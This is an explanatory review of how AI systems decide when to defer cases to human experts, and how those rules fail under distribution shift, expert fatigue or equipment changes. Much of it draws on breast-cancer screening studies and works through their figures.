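Suppose a classifier gives a 70% probability that a scan shows a tumour, and the radiologist has been right about 80% of similar scans. The classifier's diagnosis has a 30% risk of error and the radiologist's has about a 20% risk, so the system defers to the radiologist. If the classifier's probability were 95%, the system would use the classifier's diagnosis. Many systems also apply a penalty for using the expert's time. A penalty equivalent to 15 percentage points of accuracy would outweigh the radiologist's 10-point advantage in the first case, so the system would not defer.

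A neural network learns to estimate these probabilities. It has one output for each category and one more for deferring, and the outputs add up to 1. The loss above jumps between 0 and 1, which makes it hard to train on, so developers use a smooth substitute:

−log p(y) − 1[m = y] · log p(defer)

The first term rewards a high output for the true category on every case, and the second rewards a high output for deferring on cases the expert got right. If the expert is right with probability α, the best possible outputs are P(y = k | x)/(1 + α) for category k and α/(1 + α) for deferring. For the first scan, these are 0.39 for a tumour, 0.17 for no tumour and 0.44 for deferring. Choosing the option with the largest output gives the same decision as the rule.

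### Estimates from the old environment

The rule compares two estimates, both made from old data. The classifier's probabilities reflect how scans related to tumours in the training set, and the expert's expected accuracy reflects that expert's work on those scans. Both estimates stay fixed after deployment unless somebody updates them.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner. On some of its scans, the classifier still gives a probability of 95% but is right only 70% of the time, while the radiologist would be right 80% of the time. A rule with current estimates would defer these scans to the radiologist. The old rule compares 95% with 80% and leaves them to the classifier, causing 10 more errors per 100 such scans. The classifier is overconfident, meaning that its stated confidence exceeds how often it is right. Overconfidence is especially harmful under deferral because it also keeps the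 classifier's errors from reaching the expert who could correct them.

Lai and colleagues' Wikipedia classifier was often wrong about Reddit comments even when it was very confident. A deferral rule that treated its reported confidence as accurate would have left those comments to the classifier, even if a moderator could judge them more accurately.

An outdated estimate does no harm if it leaves the ranking of machine and expert unchanged. If the new scanner had lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 85%, letting it classify the scans would still be right. The accuracy lost through an outdated rule equals the share of cases that now go to the less accurate party, multiplied by the average accuracy gap between the two on those cases. If that share is 10% and the average gap is 10 points, a perfect update of the rule would raise overall accuracy by one point. The update would not recover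 accuracy that the machine or the expert had lost on cases already going to the better of the two.

### Sending unfamiliar cases to people

An obvious precaution is to let a person decide any case unlike the training data. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues built a system that does this in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023). The system is for choosing actions, such as which price to offer a customer, when the records show only the result of the action taken. They tested most of their methods on classification data, with a reward of 1 for a correct category and 0 for a wrong one.

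Gao and colleagues point out that unfamiliar cases weaken both the model that decides cases and the router, the model that assigns them. Both models learned from the same old data, so the router has little basis for detecting when the other model is unreliable. Gao and colleagues therefore put a detector in front of the router. The detector learns a boundary around the old cases, and the system sends any new case outside that boundary to a person and the rest to the router. The detector needs no examples of the new cases and no true labels, so it can work from the first day of a change.

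Gao and colleagues tested the detector under covariate shift using artificial data and a simulated person. Each case had two numerical features and two possible actions, and the average of one feature differed between the training and test data. As the difference grew, the algorithm alone did significantly worse. The system with the detector earned more than the person alone, the algorithm alone and two deferral systems without a detector, and its advantage grew with the shift.

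The design of the simulation favours this result. The simulated person ignored the feature that shifted, and the researchers drew the test cases from the same distribution whatever the size of the shift, so the person's performance could not get worse. The simulation shows that the detector helps when a change affects only the machine. To support the claim that people cope better with unfamiliar cases, Gao and colleagues cite other research, including a finding that four-year-olds outperformed image-recognition software on unfamiliar pictures.

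Sending unfamiliar cases to people doesn't improve accuracy on every task. On the short biographies in Liu, Lai and Tan's experiment, the AI was still more accurate than people working alone, so a detector that sent all of them to people would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points. On the young ICPSR defendants, the AI and people were about equally accurate, so the detector would have added work for almost no benefit. When a case is unfamiliar, there is good reason to distrust the AI's stated confidence, but a person won't necessarily do better.

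Gao and colleagues allow for this by adjusting the detector later. Once the operator has a small set of outcomes from the new environment, it can try several detector settings and keep the one with the highest total reward. If the algorithm still does well on mildly unusual cases, the best setting will leave those cases to the router.

Such a detector can miss concept drift entirely. If a word has recently become an insult, a new forum post containing it looks just like older posts that contain it. The detector can also give reviewers more cases than they can handle, since it flags cases regardless of how many people are on duty. In the earlier 1,000-case example, flagging 30% of the 800 cases the machine keeps would raise the person's load from 200 cases to 440.

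The researchers also tested deferral with real people's answers, though without a shift. On sentences from biomedical journals, with a small penalty for human time, the jointly trained system earned a reward of 237.5, compared with 235.3 for people and 231.2 for the algorithm. The system's lead over people is well within the margin of error.

### Experts whose accuracy drifts

More work or longer hours can change an expert's accuracy even if the cases stay the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. A standard deferral rule uses the same estimate of the expert's accuracy on a given kind of case at all hours.

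Mou and colleagues let that estimate vary with time in two ways. One system learns a separate deferral output for each position in a work session, so a session of 50 images has 50 outputs. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one case to the next and takes as input whether the expert's last known answer was right. Once deployed, this system can observe whether the expert was right only on cases it deferred, so after a case it classified itself, it keeps using the last outcome it observed.

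They compared both systems against a fixed rule on three tasks, using simulated experts in the main tests. The first task was to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries. The simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real crowdworkers. The table gives each system's average accuracy over a session, in percent.

| Crowdworker's pattern | Fixed rule | Output for each position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
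|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Temporary lapse, then recovery | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Improvement, then a milder decline | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

Both time-aware systems also beat the classifier alone and the expert alone, so they had complementary performance. The gains over the fixed rule were similar when the researchers replayed the crowdworkers' actual answers. The recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain could be due to chance.

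The second task was to find 14 conditions on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. Mou and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, roughly the chance that the system rates a random image with the condition above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The recurrent network raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 with one pattern of fatigue and from 0.774 to 0.806 with another. The system with an output for each position did about equally well.

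The third task was to sort tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. The experts' performance followed three invented curves: a steady decline, a warm-up followed by fatigue, and improvement with practice. The recurrent network scored 1.4, 1.3 and 0.9 points higher than the fixed rule, respectively.

Drift this strong may be rare. Of the 2,571 crowdworkers in the photograph dataset, only 18 lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, and the researchers chose their three from those 18. For the X-rays, they took the shape of the weekly pattern from a study of 117,402 radiology reports and scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it. They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform. Ordinary fatigue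 might therefore have little effect on deferral decisions, unless the machine and the expert are so close in accuracy that a small change reverses which one is more accurate.

In the main tests, the experts also followed the same pattern in use as in training, so the system had in effect learned when the expert would be tired. This is why the recurrent network did almost as well without feedback. The network helped less when the change was unexpected. When Mou and colleagues lowered the experts' accuracy by 15 points for five images, without retraining the system, the network's gain over the fixed rule during the dip shrank from 3.3 points to 2.4 for the first crowdworker, from 2.2 to 0.7 for the second and from 0.9 to under 0.2 for the third.

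Other tests extended the sessions by ten images beyond the length used in training. When the third crowdworker's accuracy was 10 points lower than at the end of the original session, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the fixed rule, despite being able to adapt. The simpler system, which reused its last deferral output, stayed ahead of the fixed rule in every such test.

### Thresholds that change after every case

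*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed and continually updated rules for a system that produces prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of categories, such as "pneumonia or bronchitis", that should include the true one. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does. A method can achieve high coverage by listing every category, so a good method also keeps its sets small.

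The person first lists the categories they find plausible. The algorithm then removes some and adds others, using its own probabilities and two thresholds, one for categories the person listed and one for those they left out. This is closer to combination than to deferral, because the person and the machine both contribute to every case. However, thresholds fitted to old data go out of date just as a deferral rule does.

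The operator chooses how often the algorithm may remove a true category that the person had listed, say 5% of the time. The thresholds apply to a score, 1 minus the algorithm's probability for the category, and the final set includes a category if its score is at or below the threshold. After each case, the system sees the true category. If the person had listed it, the threshold for listed categories changes by

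η · (1[the algorithm removed it] − 0.05)

where η is the step size. With η at 0.05, a wrongful removal raises the threshold by 0.0475, which makes the algorithm more lenient, and a correct inclusion lowers it by 0.0025. Nineteen inclusions cancel one removal, so the error rate settles at 5%. The other threshold updates in the same way after cases where the person had left out the true category.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the average error rate approaches its target for any sequence of cases, even if the person's habits change. The guarantee takes many cases to become useful. With the settings above, it keeps the average error rate within 21 percentage points of the target after 100 cases in which the person had listed the true category, and within about 2 points after 1,000. It also covers only the average over the whole period, so it allows many errors just after a change if there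 are very few later.

One experiment used 1,200 photographs with varying amounts of visual noise, which people had sorted into 16 categories. The researchers made lists of the most common human answers, then changed conditions as the cases arrived. In one test, they lengthened the lists from two categories to three to imitate a change in the person's strategy. In another, they switched from strong to weaker noise. Error rates stayed close to the targets in both tests when the thresholds were updated, but drifted away and did not recover when the thresholds were fixed. The updated system also had higher coverage than the human lists alone and produced smaller sets than the AI alone at the same coverage.

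The fixed thresholds did not fit even the first cases, because the researchers had tuned them on one-category lists for the strategy test and on images with less noise than any in the stream for the noise test. The comparison therefore shows what happens to a rule from another environment, but it shows little about how quickly a well-fitted rule goes out of date. The strategy change was also artificial, since no person in the experiment was responding to the AI.

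A test without a shift gives an idea of how large the benefit is. On the noisiest photographs, the most common human answer was right 72% of the time. The combined system produced sets that included the right category 88% of the time and averaged 1.36 categories. The AI alone needed an average of 1.48 categories to reach the same rate. Somebody still has to choose one category from each set, so the final accuracy could be lower than 88%.

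Noorani and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic patient records, ordered from younger to older patients. GPT-5 served as the AI, and a rule-based diagnostic program produced the "human" lists. The updated system again had better coverage than the "human" lists and smaller sets than the AI.

### Experts who come and go

The methods so far assume that one expert, or one source of human answers, is always available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) deals with a pool of experts whose members change, as on a hospital rota. For each case, the system is told which experts are available and either classifies the case itself or defers to one of them. It then receives feedback on whether that choice was correct, but not on whether other choices would have been.

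A system that always makes the choice it currently rates best might never collect the data that would show another expert has improved. Dang and colleagues' system therefore chooses at random on a small share of cases. In a task with two categories and one available expert, it can assign either category or defer to the expert. If it explores on 6% of cases, it picks each of these three options on 2% of them, so 4% of cases receive a random category, and half of those categories are wrong. A forum might accept these errors to keep the deferral rule up to date, but they would be hard to justify to patients.

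Dang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the system's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule of the same kind, chosen with hindsight. Over T cases, the limit grows in proportion to T^(2/3), so the limit on average regret per case shrinks as T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many cases. Under a stricter condition, the limit on total regret eventually grows only with the square root of T, and halving the limit on average regret takes four times as many cases. If no fixed rule of that kind suits both the old and the new conditions, the system can have low regret and still be inaccurate.

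### What updating requires

All these updating methods depend on learning the right answers, preferably soon. When Mou and colleagues delivered outcomes to the recurrent network only once every ten images, the benefit of feedback for the crowdworker with the sharp decline fell from 0.36 points to 0.15. Reversing a random 30% of the outcomes reduced it only to 0.27. Delay did more harm because old outcomes reflect the expert's past performance, while occasional errors in fresh outcomes partly cancel out.

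The correct label is often unavailable when it is needed, as with predictions of reoffending or the child-welfare calls that Allegheny County never investigated. On many platforms, a moderator's decision is the only label a post gets. If the operator treats that decision as correct, the moderator will never appear to be wrong, and the system will have no way to detect fatigue.

The operator also needs some cases that both the classifier and the expert have judged. It can easily run the classifier on deferred cases and score the predictions once the answers arrive. But the expert doesn't judge the cases the classifier keeps, so the operator can't tell how well the expert would have done on them. This is a particular problem after a period of poor performance by the expert. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when its expert recovers, and they suggest deferring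 occasionally just to gather feedback.

An operator could do this by also sending the person a random sample of the cases the machine keeps. Suppose the person is right about 80% of these cases and the machine about 70%. If their errors are independent, a sample of 400 has roughly a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At 40 sampled cases a day, collecting the sample takes ten days, plus however long the true answers take to arrive. The machine's answer can stand in the meantime, so the audit doesn't require deciding anyone's case at random.

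Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use a running record of an expert's accuracy to monitor individual workers, and argue that it should be used only for deferral decisions. Much of this research relies on simulated experts because suitable records are lacking. Standard training needs an expert's answer for every training case, and neither the X-ray dataset nor the tweet dataset contains individual experts' answers over time.

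### Human accuracy depends on how the work is divided

Designing a deferral rule requires knowing the expert's accuracy on each kind of case, but that accuracy can depend on the rule itself. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) present a method that accounts for this. They studied fact-checking with participants recruited online, who judged whether statements were true or false and could look them up on Google.

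The method relies on a function V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI's assessment that it is true with probability x. The AI's assessments must be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements it rates at 0.7 are true. Acting alone, the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best design lets the AI classify a statement alone if this probability exceeds V(x), and otherwise gives the statement to a person. Economists call V a sufficient statistic because the designer needs no other information about how people think or how much effort they make.

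In the first stage of the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues measured V using assessments from GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment were less accurate than the AI alone, mainly because they placed too much weight on their own information. The best design therefore automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's assessment of those uncertain cases added almost nothing. In the second stage, the researchers tested five designs, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction. The experiment did not include distribution shift, but it is a stronger test of a division of work than a simulation, because real people could have behaved differently from the forecast.

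If people do not see the AI's assessments, their accuracy depends on which statements the AI has already dealt with. For example, if half of all statements are true and the system automatically rejects those the AI considers most likely to be false, perhaps 70% of the remaining statements are true. People who know this will be more willing to believe a statement, so their accuracy changes from V(0.5) to V(0.7). The standard deferral rule does not account for this response, because it treats the expert's accuracy on a case as fixed, regardless of which other cases the expert receives.

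With this method, an operator who replaces the AI can combine the new model's assessments with the existing estimate of V, without new experiments on people. Agarwal and colleagues did this in a 2026 revision of their paper, replacing GPT-4o with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design gave people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. An operator who kept the old division of work after such an upgrade would pay people to check many statements that the AI could now handle better alone.

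Reusing V in this way assumes that people's accuracy depends on the AI only through the probability x. This assumption is less likely to hold if people and the AI use the same information. In the experiment, their assessments were only weakly correlated among statements with the same truth value, with coefficients of 0.13 and 0.20. The measured V is also specific to the experiment's participants and statements, and to the option of a web search. If a new topic is harder to look up, V will be lower even if the AI is just as accurate.

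When the AI gets worse, the operator has to recalibrate it before using V. Suppose V(0.9) is 85% and V(0.7) is 75%. The AI should classify the statements it rates at 0.9, since it gets 90% of them right and people get only 85%. After a shift, only 70% of the statements with that rating are true. Recalibration changes their rating to 0.7, and the rule then sends them to people, who get 75% right. The operator can correct the rating with a sample of newly labelled statements, but must test people again to find out whether V has changed.

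## Breast-cancer screening when the equipment or the population changes

A routine software upgrade to an X-ray machine can immediately create a need to recalibrate the AI used in breast-cancer screening. Screening also provides unusually good data on hybrids, because hospitals keep the images, the radiologists' original decisions and the diagnoses that followed. Researchers can run an AI on old images from several places and compare how the radiologists, the AI and a hybrid of the two perform on the same women.

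### How AI fits into screening

In Britain and Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts), and a third reader or a consensus meeting settles disagreements. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* lists three uses for AI: supporting a radiologist's decision, replacing some of the human reading, and choosing which images get one reader or two.

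The AI scores each examination for cancer risk. Under decision referral, a form of deferral, the programme sets two thresholds. The AI clears examinations that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and leaves the rest to radiologists.

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the programme calls back for more tests. If a share p of the women have cancer and the programme calls back everyone the reader flags, then

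recall rate = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

Screening finds cancer in well under 1% of women, so most recalls are false alarms. A programme that recalled nobody would be more than 99% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of screening performance, and the drops below are given separately for sensitivity and specificity.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

Researchers ran a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 examinations from the Grampian region of Scotland, dating from 2016 to 2019. They compared it with the first radiologist to read each image. The AI had no part in the women's care, so the study provides evidence about the radiologists and the AI working separately, not as a hybrid.

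Mia's maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines, including those of Grampian's supplier, but had not evaluated it on the model of machine Grampian used.

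Kheiron then used local images to choose a higher threshold, 0.2938. This lowered the recall rate, and the researchers could then see that the rate jumped on a particular date at each of four machines. Mia had not changed, but the dates matched an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
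| Radiologist's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Radiologist's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| Radiologist's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The upgrade changed how the machines processed images, apparently enough to triple the AI's recall rate without harming the radiologists' reading. (The later sensitivity figure rests on only 66 cancers, so a modest fall could have gone unseen.)

Separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 and 0.4319, reduced Mia's recall rate to 13.0% on images that Kheiron had not used to set them. With these thresholds, Mia detected 91.4% of the cancers found by screening, while the first radiologist detected 86.1% with a recall rate of 5.4%. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds. But its recall rate was still above the British limit of 9%, and the researchers concluded that Mia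 would work best alongside human readers.

Mia's AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how well a system ranks cases, was 0.95 over the whole dataset. The upgrade therefore seems to have raised the scores more than it changed their order, and a new threshold can largely correct for the increase. But choosing a threshold requires cancer cases, and so few had been found since the upgrade that the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 extra cases. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, screening on one of these machines would take roughly a year to find that many.

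### What a fixed threshold does

In Scotland the scores went up, but another change could just as easily lower them. A simple model shows how either shift would affect a hybrid that uses decision referral. Suppose 100,000 women attend and 800 have cancer. The scores of the healthy women and of those with cancer follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.95. The programme sets its thresholds so that the AI clears 60% of healthy women and flags 2%. Then all the scores shift up or down together by half a standard deviation, while the thresholds stay the same.

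| Examinations (rounded) | Scores rise | No change | Scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI | 39,900 | 59,500 | 76,900 |
| Left to radiologists | 53,500 | 38,000 | 22,300 |
| Flagged by the AI | 6,600 | 2,500 | 900 |
| Cancers among those cleared | 4 | 15 | 46 |

If the AI's scores rise, the radiologists have about 40% more images to read, and the AI flags more than twice as many women. Only 9% of the flagged women have cancer, compared with 20% before, so radiologists who check the flags have more reason to dismiss them. However, the AI clears fewer women who have cancer.

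If scores fall, the radiologists' workload shrinks by about 40% and the AI clears three times as many cancers. Those cancers go undetected until they cause symptoms or a later screening round finds them. A fall in scores is therefore more dangerous than a rise. It is also harder to notice, because staff will complain within days about extra images, while a lighter workload looks like the intended effect of using the AI.

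The AI's AUC is 0.95 in all three columns because moving every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. An evaluation that reports only the AUC would not reveal the problem.

### Radiology AI on outside images

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies that tested an AI both on images from where it was developed and on images from elsewhere. The median loss of AUC was about 0.03. All six studies used CT or MRI scans, so this figure is a rough baseline for AI working alone and isn't specific to mammography. The paper also cites a larger review of 86 algorithms, of which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC.

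A small drop in AUC can accompany a large drop in sensitivity or specificity at the threshold in use. In one of the six studies, an AI that detects neck fractures was tested on older accident victims. Its sensitivity barely changed (from 85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. That test included only about 50 patients without fractures, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Some reported drops in performance come partly from the choice of measure. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a chest X-ray AI's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.831 in the laboratory to 0.653 in a Vietnamese hospital. But 48.4% of the training images were abnormal, compared with 27.9% of the hospital's, and F1 falls when abnormal images are rarer.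 With the sensitivity and specificity it showed in the hospital, the AI would have scored about 0.74 on images with the training set's mix. If the laboratory test also had that mix, roughly half the drop came from the change in mix (label shift) and half from the AI reading images less accurately.

### Decision referral at two new sites

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, took all six measurements for a hybrid. They trained an AI on mammograms from six German screening sites and set its two thresholds on a separate sample from the same sites. They then tested it, with the thresholds unchanged, on other women from those sites (internal data) and on women from two other sites (external data).

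Each cell gives the percentage on internal data, then on external data, with the drop in brackets.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 85.7 → 87.2 (−1.5) | 93.4 → 93.4 (0.0) |
| AI alone | 84.2 → 84.6 (−0.4) | 89.5 → 91.3 (−1.8) |
| Hybrid | 89.7 → 89.8 (−0.1) | 93.8 → 94.3 (−0.5) |

The hybrid outperforms both the radiologists alone and the AI alone on both datasets. None of the three performed worse at the new sites, so the test can't show whether a change in environment harms a hybrid's performance more than that of its parts. The hybrid's lead over the radiologists in sensitivity narrowed from 4.0 points to 2.6, because the radiologists at the new sites were better.

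The images from the new sites were probably similar to those the AI was trained on. They came from three manufacturers whose machines had also supplied training images, and Leibig and colleagues left other manufacturers out of the test. The share of examinations that the AI correctly cleared went from 60.7% to 63.0%, so its scores can't have changed much. In Grampian, by contrast, the same threshold gave two very different recall rates on one model of machine.

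The thresholds also affect the margin for error. At thresholds chosen to save more labour, the AI correctly cleared 73.8% of the external examinations, and the hybrid's sensitivity was 86.8%, below the radiologists' 87.2%. The difference was not significant, but a programme using these thresholds would have little margin if scores later fell.

Leibig and colleagues simulated the hybrid by combining the AI's confident decisions with the radiologists' recorded ones, assuming that radiologists would accept every clearance and flag from the AI. They counted only cancers that screening had found, which leaves out those that both radiologists missed. Vara, the company that makes the AI, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

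### CoDoC in England and the United States

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) examines a bigger change of setting. Its system, CoDoC, is an add-on for a diagnostic AI that a hospital can't alter. CoDoC learns a deferral rule from a sample of past cases in the usual way, but the rule depends only on the AI's score. An adjustable parameter controls how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.

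With few cancers in the sample, many pairs of thresholds fit equally well, and some will do badly on new cases. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The smoothing made almost no difference with large samples, but with small ones it beat the method of Leibig and colleagues, which searches for thresholds directly.

Dvijotham and colleagues first tested CoDoC on 25,856 women in England, with the system deferring to the first reader. They then tested the same AI at an American screening centre whose patients it had not been trained on. The table gives the English results, then the American ones, with the drop in brackets.

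| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 62.7 → 50.0 (12.7) | 92.8 → 88.0 (4.8) |
| AI alone | 64.9 → 48.3 (16.6) | 93.9 → 86.3 (7.6) |
| Hybrid set for sensitivity | 72.6 → 56.9 (15.7) | 91.8 → 87.5 (4.3) |
| Hybrid set for specificity | 64.4 → 50.0 (14.4) | 96.5 → 91.2 (5.3) |

(The study labels its American datasets inconsistently. These are the figures that match its description of the new population.)

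Both hybrids' performance dropped less than the AI's. The radiologists lost the least sensitivity, so they were the most robust by that measure. But a hybrid was still the better choice after the move, because both hybrids matched or beat the radiologists, apart from half a point of specificity. The lead was small in absolute terms. The hybrid tuned for sensitivity caught about 12 more of the 174 cancers in the American test than the radiologists did.

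The English and American radiologists were different people doing somewhat different jobs, so the drop in the radiologists' own performance isn't a loss of skill. The American centre screened women every year, and its readers also had three-dimensional images. The sensitivities are lower than in Leibig and colleagues' study partly because the English data count cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the scan, including ones that no reader saw.

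CoDoC did not use its English rule in America. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a new one to 8,783 local examinations with 139 cancers. The comparison shows that a hybrid can do well in a new place after someone has adjusted it there, but not how the old rule would have performed before the adjustment. A hospital that has just upgraded its equipment would still be using the old rule.

They also report that 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to beat both the AI and the clinician. At the American centre's cancer rate, a random sample of 40 women would include fewer than one with cancer on average, so this sample must have had a much higher proportion of cancers. Finding enough cancers is the slow part of collecting such a sample, as in Scotland.

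A further test combined CoDoC with another developer's AI at a New York hospital. The radiologists and the hybrid both had a sensitivity of 96.7%, but the hybrid's specificity was 90.9%, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%. The test included only about 30 cancers, so the AI's ten-point deficit in sensitivity is a difference of three women.

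Among English women over 70, the AI's specificity was much worse than the radiologist's. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, although it was not given their ages, and recovered much of the lost specificity. The radiologist alone still did better, so an older population would be a hard test for such a system.

### Hybrids in routine use

The largest study of actual use is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It included 461,818 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023 and used a later version of the AI that Leibig and colleagues had tested.

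The hybrid was an advice system, more cautious than the simulated one. The AI tagged low-risk examinations as normal, but radiologists still opened them. If a radiologist judged an examination normal and the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning prompted the radiologist to look again.

After statistical adjustment, readers with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and readers without it found 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The study did not test the AI alone or compare results before and after a change in the environment.

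Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and they tended to use it on easier ones. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but adjustment is less reliable than random assignment. The choice also makes a possible sign of overreliance harder to interpret. Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when at least one of them used the AI and 2.3 when neither did. Yet they recalled women in this group slightly more often with the AI than without it, and the detection rates are based on a total of 45 cancers.

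Eisemann and colleagues report that the Swedish MASAI trial also found more cancers with AI. They cite it alongside two other prospective studies that agreed on detection but not on recall, and they consider all three too uniform in sites, equipment and radiologists to represent screening in general. PRAIM is much more varied, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Its subgroup analyses divide women by age, breast density and whether they had attended screening before. Detection was 12% to 23% higher with AI in each of these subgroups, but the subgroups mix women from every site and machine.

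### Why good averages don't test a sudden change

Suppose a study covers 12 equally busy sites for 20 months, and the AI flags 10% of women at each. Two months before the end, an upgrade at one site triples its rate to 30%. The average for the whole study rises only to 10.2%, so readers of the published results would not notice the serious problem facing radiologists at that site.

Splitting results by manufacturer helps only if each manufacturer's machines behave alike. Grampian's machines were all the same make and model. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists at least nine software versions from that manufacturer in a single dataset. In Britain, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, set out to count the differences in image settings that might affect AI, which suggests that programmes have not routinely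 tracked them.

A test across sites also differs from a change over time in how people have prepared for it. Developers usually choose thresholds with a mix of sites in mind, and a new site can check the AI before relying on it, but an upgrade comes after those checks. Sharma and Ng (2023), in a study from Mia's maker, could therefore be right that its AI suited different equipment and countries, even though recall tripled at individual machines in the Grampian data.

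Something similar happened with Google's mammography AI in England. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, in which the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first reader. The researchers then ran the AI live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found a distribution shift that required new thresholds.

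In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one answer, which is to set a separate threshold for each kind of machine. Their 22,673 Swiss mammograms came from three devices but included only 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device, so any threshold fitted to one device would be imprecise.

A change is much easier to detect than to correct for, because detecting it doesn't require any diagnoses. A Grampian machine screened roughly 90 women a week. If the AI normally flags about 11 in 100 women and starts flagging 31 in 100, a chart of flags per machine would show the change in little more than a week. The same chart would also show a fall in scores, which would give radiologists no reason to complain.

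The chart doesn't show whether the machine or the population has changed. In PRAIM, readers without AI recalled 96.5 per 1,000 first-time attenders and 25.7 per 1,000 women who had attended before. If the share of first-timers at a site rose from 17% to 40%, its recall rate would rise from about 38 to 54 per 1,000 even though nothing was wrong. Raising the threshold to bring the rate back down would then cause cancers to be missed, so staff need to check who is attending and the machine's software log before they adjust anything.

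## Combining independent human and machine judgements

Double reading in breast screening already combines independent judgements. Replacing the second radiologist with an AI produces a hybrid confirmation tree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyse this method for tasks with two categories in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. One person and the AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides the case.

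When the AI advises a person, its answer can change how they read the case, as it did for the nurses. In the tree, people don't see the AI's answer, so they make only the mistakes they would have made unaided. An analyst can therefore forecast the tree's accuracy by testing people and the AI separately on the same cases, a method that failed for the nurses. The second person, who breaks ties, also must not know which answer came from the AI, because knowing would let the AI influence their judgement.

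### How much of the AI's drop gets through

Let h be the probability that a person is right and a the probability that the AI is right. Assume for now that both people are equally skilled and that all errors are independent, so one party's mistake on a case says nothing about whether the others will make it. The tree is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person is right as well:

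accuracy = h·a + h[h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a] = h² + 2h(1 − h)·a

If a shift weakens the AI but leaves people's skill unchanged, the tree's accuracy drops by 2h(1 − h) times the drop in the AI's accuracy, where h is the people's accuracy. This multiplier is never more than 0.5, and it shrinks as h rises above 50%. It is 0.32 when people are right 80% of the time and 0.18 when they are right 90% of the time.

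If people are right 80% of the time and the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the tree's accuracy falls from 92.8% to 83.2%. That is a drop of 9.6 points, compared with 30 for the AI, and the tree is still more accurate than one person alone.

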